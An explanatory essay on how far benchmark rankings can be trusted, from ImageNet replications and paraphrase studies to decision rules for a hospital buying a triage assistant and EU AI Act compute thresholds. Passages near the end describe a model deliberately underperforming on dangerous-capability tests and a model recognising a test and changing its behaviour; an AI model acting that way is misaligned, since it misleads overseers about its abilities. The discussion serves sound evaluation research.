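Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, since they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in the usual way of matching new images to old ones. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. So a detail of how people selected the photographs had moved the scores by about eight points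 without changing the models' ranking much.

The order was less reliable at the top. The best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first. These two models were only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

### Reworded questions and new tasks

Dipam Paul's 2026 workshop paper, *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, makes a similar case for language models. Paul argues that a benchmark only has to be reliable to rank methods, but has to be valid to support a claim about an ability. If so, rewording a test should leave the ranking intact, while changing the structure of its tasks should make scores fall sharply.

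To compare two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's τ. They take every pair of models and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D, which here has nothing to do with the discrepancy):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs. Paul reports a τ above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order.

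The data almost certainly come from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which gives the same total for its paraphrases as Paul does. Both totals are one higher than the sum of the paper's figures for the six benchmarks, which is 264,760. GPT-4o mini rewrote each of about 53,000 original questions five times. Lunardi and colleagues found that 34 models kept roughly the same ranking while their accuracy fell significantly.

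This is good evidence about rewording, but it was an easy test of stability. The models' average accuracy ranged from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing achieves on questions with four options. Most pairs of models were so far apart that no plausible rewording would have swapped them. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the questions, was also one of the models ranked.

Other studies have found rankings that change much more easily. *State of What Art?* (2024) reworded the instructions for a task instead of the individual questions, and both the scores and the order of several OpenAI models varied widely. The two results are compatible. When thousands of questions are reworded separately, the changes help different models and largely cancel out, but an instruction that one model misinterprets can affect all its answers. Lunardi and colleagues also kept the order of the answer options fixed,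 and *RankShift* (2026) describes research in which changing that order substantially altered a leaderboard.

Paul's evidence that scores collapse on new kinds of task is weaker. The most dramatic example is a drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. But the scoring changed along with the tasks. The forum user momom2 explains in *momom2's shortform* that ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, and complains that this punishes anything less efficient than a person. A model can therefore score badly on environments it solves. The ranking isn't very informative when scores are this low either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models.

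In Paul's other example, the score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the ranking stayed the same. The sixteen-point drop is moderate, and the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may account for some of it.

The standard for rankings in Paul's theory is also too low. A reliable test puts systems in the same order every time, but that order may have nothing to do with the goal. Typing tests, for example, rank people very consistently, but their rankings wouldn't help a hospital choose a surgeon.

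### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The standard advice in statistics was to lock test data away so that nobody could adapt to it, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for years. According to its publisher, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) investigates why this worked anyway. Hardt sets out the main argument in an essay of the same title for the institute.

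Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and that their scores carry over poorly to other settings, but argues that researchers mostly needed the rankings. A laboratory deciding which of two designs to develop further needs the better one to come out ahead and stay ahead on other data. It can make that choice without knowing that one gets exactly 78% of photographs right. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agreed with those on ImageNet, and the ImageNet rankings carried over to many other datasets.

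The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. It has different categories and noisy images from the web. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because every design was trained on the same data, the test compared methods without differences in training data.

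Benchmark results could also override expert opinion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview with Hardt, recounts that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods in a 1987 test of speech recognition. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet and set off the boom in deep learning. A committee of prominent researchers might well have chosen the losing approach both times.

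This history shows that progress coincided with the use of benchmarks, but not how much slower progress would have been without them. Bigger datasets and faster chips surely mattered too. The replications support Hardt's view more strongly, because they show that researchers who followed the rankings were choosing designs that also worked better elsewhere.

Hardt doesn't think this defence transfers automatically to language models. Developers used to train competing image classifiers on the same data, but each language model has its own training data, which is often secret. Salaudeen, in *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, concludes that a ranking of today's models is a poor guide to which method is better. One model may lead because its design is better, or because its developers trained it more on similar questions.

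Another difference is that leaderboards now combine many tests, and there is no perfect way to do this. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A beats B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They finish below both A and B on the first two tests, but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test, which raises its average rank to 2 and puts B in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

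*BenchScope* (2026) found a similar pattern in a ranking that combined six real benchmarks. Dropping one benchmark left about 97% of model pairs in the same order (τ = 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth. With random weights on the six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. A headline naming the "number one" model is therefore less reliable than the ranking's overall order.

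### Giving every model the same practice

In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, giving every model the same practice before the test removed most of the newer models' lead over older ones. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined whether this would also make different benchmarks rank models more similarly.

The researchers used 24 benchmarks, each with its own training questions, and 61 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions before giving it that benchmark's test, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models in all.

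Without the practice, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55. With the practice, the average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of pairs, and the τ between the mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

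The fine-tuning might have created this agreement, for instance by making all the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models that had been through only the first stage of training, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). So the fine-tuning seems to have revealed a difference that was already there.

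That difference may be mostly one of scale. After the practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and that factor rose with the computing power used in training. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so it isn't surprising that the larger ones learned more from the same practice. A buyer choosing between two models of similar size should expect less agreement than the averages suggest.

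The method measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which matters most to a buyer who plans to fine-tune the model. The ordinary ranking is more relevant to a buyer who will use it without fine-tuning.

Practical obstacles remain. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the first obstacle with a version of the method that needs no training questions. This version brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together.

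### Guiding builders and certifying readiness

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses. Koyejo compares one use to a compass, which helps developers see how to improve a system, and the other to a certificate that a system is ready. The results on ImageNet support using benchmarks as a compass, and most criticism of benchmarks is aimed at their use as certificates.

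People who evaluate schools and social programmes have had terms for this distinction since 1967, when Michael Scriven separated formative from summative evaluation. Formative evaluation happens during development and helps people improve what they are making. Summative evaluation comes at the end and judges whether it works. A quiz that a teacher sets in October to find out what to explain again is formative, and an examination in June that decides whether a pupil passes is summative. A quiz that is too hard for everyone can still be useful, but an examination that is too hard fails pupils who should have passed.

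The uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. If developers at the tutoring company pick the worse of two training methods because of a misleading benchmark, they lose a few weeks and can try again. If the company launches a bad tutor because it scored well, the harm falls on the children, who had no say in choosing the test. Koyejo adds that a company can at least run a trial before relying on a product, whereas a regulator often has to judge from evidence that others supply, or act after the harm. The developers it regulates also have a reason to optimise for whatever test it names.

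Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. In *More than Marketing?* (2025), which Koyejo co-wrote and describes in the essay, Hardy and colleagues interviewed people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. They often found in-house tests for specific tasks inadequate too, because the targets were poorly defined and didn't reflect real use.

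The interview results count against the idea that professionals routinely treat benchmarks as authorities. Many apparently understand the limits of benchmarks and still find the comparisons useful. But these are people's own descriptions of their decisions, and people may rely on a score more than they admit.

Koyejo's division slightly oversimplifies the consequences of mistakes. One laboratory's mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, but a whole field that follows the same misleading ranking may take decades to notice.

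### Ideas that score poorly at first

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), beating the best previous score has become the main way to justify a new method in machine learning. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that this makes it hard for some valuable ideas to survive. A new method has to compete with established ones that have had years of tuning and software written to suit them, and its value may depend on hardware or data that don't exist yet.

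Their best example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine did better on benchmarks, and most researchers moved to it. Neural networks overtook it once faster chips and more data were available. Similarly, researchers had tried neural approaches to machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s.

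The rankings in these cases were probably correct. Support vector machines worked better on the computers and datasets of the time, and a company that needed a working product was right to use them. The mistake was to treat a ranking of existing systems as a forecast of which idea had more potential. A benchmark result in 2012 helped to correct that mistake by changing people's minds.

One objection is that every example eventually succeeded, and nobody can count the good ideas that were abandoned. Lotfi and colleagues concede this. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. They also cite research showing that the range of topics in AI has narrowed, though they acknowledge that computing costs and the influence of large companies may have contributed. The evidence doesn't establish how much progress benchmarks have prevented,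 but it justifies spending some money on methods that currently rank low. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences judge papers under several separate standards, so that a new idea with poor scores could still be accepted.

Safety rankings are harder to check than rankings of image classifiers. Researchers could check the classifiers because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a spaniel. People disagree about what makes a system safe or aligned with human values, and nobody has shown that the systems that lead on today's safety benchmarks also behave best in use. Researchers can check some narrower risks, such as whether a system leaks private data. For the broader ones, even using a benchmark to guide research requires more trust than it did with ImageNet.

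### What a ranking can decide

A ranking is good grounds for choosing which methods to develop, or which models to test further, if the comparison was fair. A fair comparison requires testing the models under the same conditions, which published scores often don't guarantee. In September 2026 the companies' own figures suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at coding than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) warns that companies often publish such figures with very little information about the prompts, tools and software used to produce them.

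The models also need to have had similar preparation, or the evaluator has to correct for the difference. The gap between their scores has to be clearly larger than the noise, which it rarely is among the leaders on a saturated test. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only the half of each benchmark's questions that showed the least bias between model families. On four of five benchmarks, nearly tied models changed places more often than they did with a comparable random half. A buyer facing a near tie would do better to choose on price, or on a test closer to the intended use.

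A ranking cannot show that the best system is good enough, because the systems ranked may all be bad. Decisions to launch a product, approve a medical device or let an agent work unsupervised depend on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does. A ranking provides neither, so both need to be measured in the setting where people will use the system.

The tutoring company can therefore use a mathematics ranking to cut its list from twenty models to three, provided it allows for some models having been trained more on similar problems. It then has to try those three with children. If pupils using the best of them learn no more about fractions than pupils without a tutor, the company shouldn't launch it, even if it came first on every benchmark.

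## Rules for using benchmark results in decisions

A ranking can shorten a list of systems, but someone still has to decide whether to use the top one. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that reads nurses' intake notes in the emergency department and suggests which patients should see a doctor first. The assistant scored 92% on a 500-question medical exam benchmark. The hospital has a rule to buy any assistant that scores above 90%, so it buys this one and turns down a rival that scored 89%.

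The rule takes five minutes to apply, and salespeople can't argue with it. But a score of 92% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true rate could be slightly below 90%, and the gap between the two assistants is only 1.6 standard errors. A nurse's note may also just read "chest pain, ?anxious", unlike an exam question. Nobody has checked whether either assistant would help doctors reach seriously ill patients sooner. If someone in the department had evidence that it wouldn't, the rule would not take that evidence into account.

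Researchers and safety engineers have proposed several rules that would let the hospital use the 92% score as evidence. All of them take time or money.

### State the goal and the claim first

The hospital should write down its goal and what would count as success before it sees any results. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that whatever the assistant did well was what mattered. Here the goal is for doctors to reach seriously ill patients sooner, and the claim is that nurses will recognise more urgent cases with the assistant than without it.

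*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria publicly before they run a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says researchers should also disclose their pilot runs. A researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before choosing one may not be doing anything wrong, but should tell readers about all fifteen.

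*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing AI research agents, turns this into a formula. Before the test, the evaluator fixes δ, the smallest improvement worth having. The system meets the standard only if

lower confidence limit of (system's result − baseline result) ≥ δ

Suppose the hospital sets δ at two percentage points and runs a trial. Doctors judge afterwards that 400 patients in each group needed urgent care. Nurses recognised 85% of them without the assistant and 91% with it. The gain is 6 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 points, and the assistant just meets the standard. It would have missed a standard of three points, so anyone who chose the standard after seeing the result could have justified either decision.

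A standard fixed in advance may turn out to be bad. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) points out that every release threshold trades the risk of blocking safe systems against the risk of letting dangerous ones through, and the hospital may misjudge that trade-off. The hospital can still change the standard later, as long as it records the change and the reason.

### Keep a check that nobody trains or selects on

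To notice when training or selection has made the exam score unreliable, the hospital needs a measure that wasn't used for either. The trial is one such measure, and a cheaper one is a set of 300 past cases with known outcomes from the hospital's own records, which it never shows to any supplier.

Even if the check is secret, a useless assistant can get through by luck when the hospital uses it repeatedly. If such an assistant has a 5% chance of passing and its supplier submits five versions, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. With 27 versions, the number that Singh and colleagues found one company testing privately on Chatbot Arena, the chance is 75%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* deals with this through an error budget, in which every confirmatory test uses up part of a fixed allowance once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. Limiting each of five attempts to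 a 1% chance of a false pass keeps the total risk within 5%, but the same trial then needs about twice as many patients to show the same thing.

### Use several measures whose errors differ

In the 2000s the government judged English emergency departments by how many patients they saw within four hours. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, report that some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency department, or made patients wait outside in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. The survey had errors too, because patients misremember how long they waited, but a hospital could not improve its survey results by keeping people in an ambulance.

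Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a range of metrics together with first-hand accounts, and involving the people whom the decision affects most. How much a second measure helps depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. If each of two tests wrongly passes a share *a* of inadequate systems, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that passes both is

*a*<sup>2</sup> + ρ*a*(1 − *a*)

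When two tests each have an error rate *a* of 20%, the chance that both are wrong is 4% if their errors are independent, 12% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% if they always make the same mistakes.

Overlap between measures can be hard to spot. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that several headline numbers sometimes come from nearly the same procedure. One benchmark, NESSiE, reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a joint score, all from keyword matching on the same pairs of cases. The joint score is useful because a model can't do well on it by refusing everything, but a fault in the keyword matching would affect all three scores. The hospital would learn little from a second medical exam and much more from its own past cases and the nurses' opinions.

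Using more measures takes more resources and makes the results harder to combine. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing them to a single score, whereas research on simple formulas supports combining them with fixed weights. The hospital can combine the results using weights set in advance and still publish each result separately.

### Limit how hard you select on one measure

Picking the highest scorer puts as much optimization pressure on the measure as the available candidates allow. Thomas and Uminsky mention an alternative, the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top fraction of the candidates, such as the top tenth. If 1% of all candidates exploit a flaw in the test, they can make up at most 10% of the top tenth, whereas the single highest scorer may well be one of them. When the measure is sound, however, the quantilizer makes a somewhat worse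 choice. It also protects against flaws only if most of the candidates are harmless to begin with.

The hospital could set a minimum of 85% on the exam, treat every assistant that meets it as equal, and choose between them on other evidence. It would then test both the 92% assistant and the 89% assistant on the past cases.

### Publish an audit trail with the score

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing the test's contents.

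Suppose the hospital's supplier reports that 100 of the 500 exam questions had been on the web, and that the assistant got 99 of those right and 361, or about 90%, of the other 400. The leak explains very little of the score, so this finding should leave the hospital more confident than it was before.

Developers often leave out basic facts about their results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't work out from those figures how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

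Publishing too much about a test can ruin it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, distinguish revealing the questions, which lets developers train on them, from revealing the procedure, such as who wrote the questions and how they checked for leaks. Ganhotra's request for verdicts on individual tasks makes sense for SWE-bench because its tasks are already public. If a test is still in use and its questions are secret, evaluators can safely publish little more than the procedure and summary results.

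### Set dates and triggers for retesting

Esposito and Zhang model how well a question separates the leading systems as

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A benchmark therefore loses value as *c* or *z* rises, and it needs a retirement plan, such as replacing any question that every leading system gets right.

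Few benchmarks seem to get this sort of care. Solanke found that 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks had stale code repositories. Safety standards can also become outdated. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, complains that the NHS's software standards had not been substantially updated since 2018 and assume that a system will behave in use as it did in testing.

The hospital could retest every six months, and whenever the supplier changes the model or the assistant contributes to a serious incident. Retesting takes staff time, and replacing old test cases makes results harder to compare from year to year. Running the old and new cases together once would make that comparison easier.

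### Separate building, testing and deciding

A supplier that tests its own product has a reason to choose a flattering test. Esposito and Zhang argue that a company can gain as much by influencing which abilities a benchmark covers as by altering scores. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest, so someone independent has to judge whether the test was adequate for the claim.

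The National Health Service (NHS) in England divides the work between supplier and hospital. The supplier must assess the risks of its product. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the hospital may demand that assessment and must then assess the product in its own setting. A drawback of separating the work is that outside testers know less about the system and may miss faults that its developers would have recognised. They are also not very independent if the supplier pays them and can choose someone else next time.

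### Name a person who must give reasons

If a decision rests on a score alone, nobody in particular has made it. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the NHS, clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out the risk assessments. The hospital should name someone to write down why the evidence is good enough and what would change the decision.

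That person also needs time. According to the BMJ Group, NHS organisations average about one full-time safety officer each, and the officers typically do this work on top of other duties. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom of information requests to count 14,747 digital tools in use, an average of 83 per organisation. Among tools with assurance data, 17.3% had both required assessments and 70.1% had no documented assessment.

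### When a failure should block release

The hospital could keep its exam threshold but use it only to decide whether the assistant goes on to a trial, rejecting it if it fails. Whether this is sensible depends on how often the exam fails suitable assistants and how often it passes unsuitable ones.

Let *a* be the probability that an inadequate assistant passes, and *b* the probability that an adequate one fails. Let *o* be the odds that the assistant is adequate before any testing, K the factor by which a good trial result multiplies those odds, and L the harm of using a bad assistant divided by the benefit of using a good one. Using the assistant is worthwhile when the odds exceed L. A pass is therefore not enough by itself if

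*o*(1 − *b*) / *a* < L

and a failure should block the assistant, even after a good trial, if

*o*K*b* / (1 − *a*) < L

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and that 95% of adequate assistants and 40% of inadequate ones pass the exam. If launching an inadequate assistant does nine times as much harm as launching an adequate one does good, the hospital needs to be 90% confident that an assistant is adequate before launching it. Suppose also that a trial goes well for 90% of adequate assistants and 5% of inadequate ones, independently of the exam, so K is 18. The hospital should be about 70% confident after a pass alone, 98% after a pass and a good trial, and 60% after a failure and a good trial. Both conditions hold, so the asymmetric rule is right here. Counting a good launch as +1 and a bad one as −9, the rule gains an average of 0.34 per assistant considered,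 compared with a gain of 0.23 from relying on the trial alone and a loss of 1.33 from relying on the exam alone.

Broken tests can reverse this. If the exam's official answers are out of date, an assistant that recommends current treatments may fail. Suppose this raises *b* from 5% to 40%. An assistant that fails the exam but does well in the trial is now 92% likely to be adequate, so the hospital should use it. If the hospital still treats a failed exam as a veto, the average gain falls to 0.18, which is worse than ignoring the exam. With these figures, the veto stops being worthwhile once *b* exceeds 30%. The faulty tests in SWE-bench show that this is a realistic risk, so a supplier should be able to appeal to someone independent by showing that the test was wrong. The hospital should also limit the number of tests that carry a veto. Ten independent tests that each wrongly fail 5% of adequate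 assistants would together block 40% of them.

Deliberate underperformance causes a different problem. In tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, a low score counts as a pass. A model that recognises the test and holds back will pass, so *a* approaches 1 and the veto is never used. A failure would still be informative, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. Kaur suggests running the same test on a model known to have the ability, to see how often the test detects it. But if only the model being evaluated holds back, this check will overstate how well the test works. On the medical exam, a model that held back would fail, so the hospital would lose a useful assistant but wouldn't be led to trust a bad one.

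The definition of failure also matters. Kaur compares the hypothesis that 1% of a model's answers are harmful with the hypothesis that 0.5% are. If 520 test prompts produced no harmful answers, the odds of the lower rate would rise by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer would still raise them by a factor of nearly 7, because a 1% rate should have produced about five. A rule that blocked release after any harmful answer would therefore count evidence for the lower rate against the model. For rarer harms, a result with no harmful answers is much weaker evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3, while one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 1.5.

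One reproducible harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce it. If testing finds only harmless answers, the model may still be able to produce a harmful one, no matter how many answers were tested.

### Where a score enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides this main claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. The British nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965, and researchers have recently adapted them for advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI example for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting them.

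The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for suggesting priorities to nurses in its emergency department. The exam score supports only one part of that claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat the step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows enough emergency medicine | 92% on the exam | Leaked questions or outdated official answers |
| It can apply this to nurses' notes | Results on 300 past cases | Notes on busy nights are much shorter than the ones tested |
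| Nurses catch its dangerous mistakes | Simulated shifts with planted errors | Nurses check less carefully once they trust it |
| The hospital will notice if it gets worse | Monthly review of missed emergencies | The supplier changes the model without telling anyone |

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in a safety argument a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case about an advanced AI system. One is that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper rates this as highly damaging to the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities, but irrelevant to the separate argument that oversight would contain the model. Another is that the human results used for comparison are noisy, so the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. A safety case can survive the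 loss of a test result if other arguments support the same conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a template for arguing that a model cannot enable cyberattacks. Tests of the model's abilities are a main component of that argument, so losing a test result would damage it far more.

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing finished systems. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for their safety. For the hospital, this means asking the supplier how it trained the assistant to handle incomplete notes, as well as how the assistant scored.

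### The hospital decides again

Under these rules, the assistant advances to the next round with its score of 92%, along with the rival that scored 89%. They do about equally well on the 300 past cases, but the hospital drops the rival because its supplier has no safety case to share. The trial shows the gain of six points, which just meets the standard. In the simulated shifts, day nurses overrule 46 of 50 dangerous suggestions, while night nurses overrule only 31.

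The safety officer approves the assistant for day shifts only. The written reasons cite the trial and the simulated shifts, and mention the exam in one sentence. The officer schedules a retest in six months, and the hospital will suspend the assistant if it contributes to two missed emergencies in any month. The original rule would have put the assistant on every shift, including those where nurses missed 19 of 50 dangerous suggestions.

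### Bias and commercial pressure

Human judgement lets back in the bias and commercial pressure that a fixed threshold helps to keep out. To limit this, the rules require the hospital to set its standard before the trial and the officer to explain any departure from it in writing. Nobody can approve an assistant that failed the exam without showing that the exam was wrong.

The officer might also be too cautious. People tend to blame an officer for harm caused by an assistant the officer approved, but seldom for rejecting one that would have helped patients. The hospital should therefore record both the systems it approves and those it refuses, and compare the officer's decisions with those the fixed standard would have produced. If the exceptions don't lead to better results after a few years, the hospital should go back to the standard.

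### Rules as boxes to tick

Staff can follow all these rules on paper without learning anything. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that it could happen with AI safety cases. They connect it with a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) report in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that some suppliers treat safety documents as an afterthought.

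Goodhart's law applies here too. If inspectors count completed safety cases, hospitals will complete more of them, even if nobody thinks harder about safety. An inspector would do better to pick a few decisions and ask what evidence changed them. If a hospital has approved 80 tools and its assessments have never delayed, restricted or altered one, it probably treats the assessments as paperwork. The NHS figures record whether organisations have the documents, not whether the documents protect patients, so they don't settle how serious the objection is.

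### The cost of expert evaluation

Esposito and Zhang argue that the shortage of experts needed for good evaluation will get worse, because few people can write the increasingly hard questions that distinguish the best models. In data on more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work, those on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. The basic argument is plausible, although the data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, and high pay for hard tasks is only indirect evidence about the cost of writing good benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang also recommend public funding, because they expect companies to spend too little on good benchmarks when most of the benefit goes to others.

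The hospital has an easier problem because the emergency doctors it already employs can review ordinary cases from their own department. It doesn't need questions that separate the world's two best models. Checking for rare harms takes the most time. To be 95% confident that dangerous advice occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent cases without any. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 500 hours of a doctor's time.

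Experts who actively look for faults can be much more efficient than ordinary test prompts at providing evidence of safety. In an illustration by Kaur, experts find a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If they find nothing, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts, when unsafe systems give harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. The experts have to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, though. If they would also find a "problem" in 85% of safe systems, finding nothing multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.5.

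Some decisions need less effort than this. A hospital choosing software to summarise its staff newsletter can reasonably go by a public score and the price. Hospitals buying the same emergency assistant can share much of the cost of evaluating it, because the supplier's safety case applies to all of them. Each hospital then pays only for the checks that depend on its own nurses and patients.

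## How laws and company policies treat test results

The hospital could write its own rules for using an exam score, but the companies that build the most capable models also have to follow laws, and several have published policies on when they will release a model. Under these rules, a test result can inform a decision or settle it. Lawyers also use an option in between called a rebuttable presumption, a rule to treat a claim as true until somebody shows that it is false. For example, courts in many countries presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, and drop the presumption if the person turns up.

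A presumption determines who has to produce evidence. The decision-maker has to accept it as authoritative until someone presents contrary evidence, and then has to weigh that evidence.

### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators evaluate with technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score, but it creates a presumption that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has such capabilities.

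A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold. A company can calculate this before it has a model to test, and teaching the model the answers to a benchmark won't change it. The figure is still approximate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), estimates have to be accurate only to within 30%, so a model reported at 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> could be over the threshold.

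A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the burden of proof lies with the provider. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and if it rejects them, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

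A provider can use benchmark results as part of its evidence to rebut the presumption. In this case, unusually, the provider wants a low score. It could get one by testing the model without tools or with poor instructions, and nobody could tell from the score alone. A low score is therefore weak evidence unless the Commission knows how hard the provider tried to get a high one.

The Commission can also add a model to the class even if it falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria for this decision. Results from benchmarks and evaluations are one criterion, which the Commission weighs as evidence alongside others such as the training data, the number of users and the kinds of input the model accepts.

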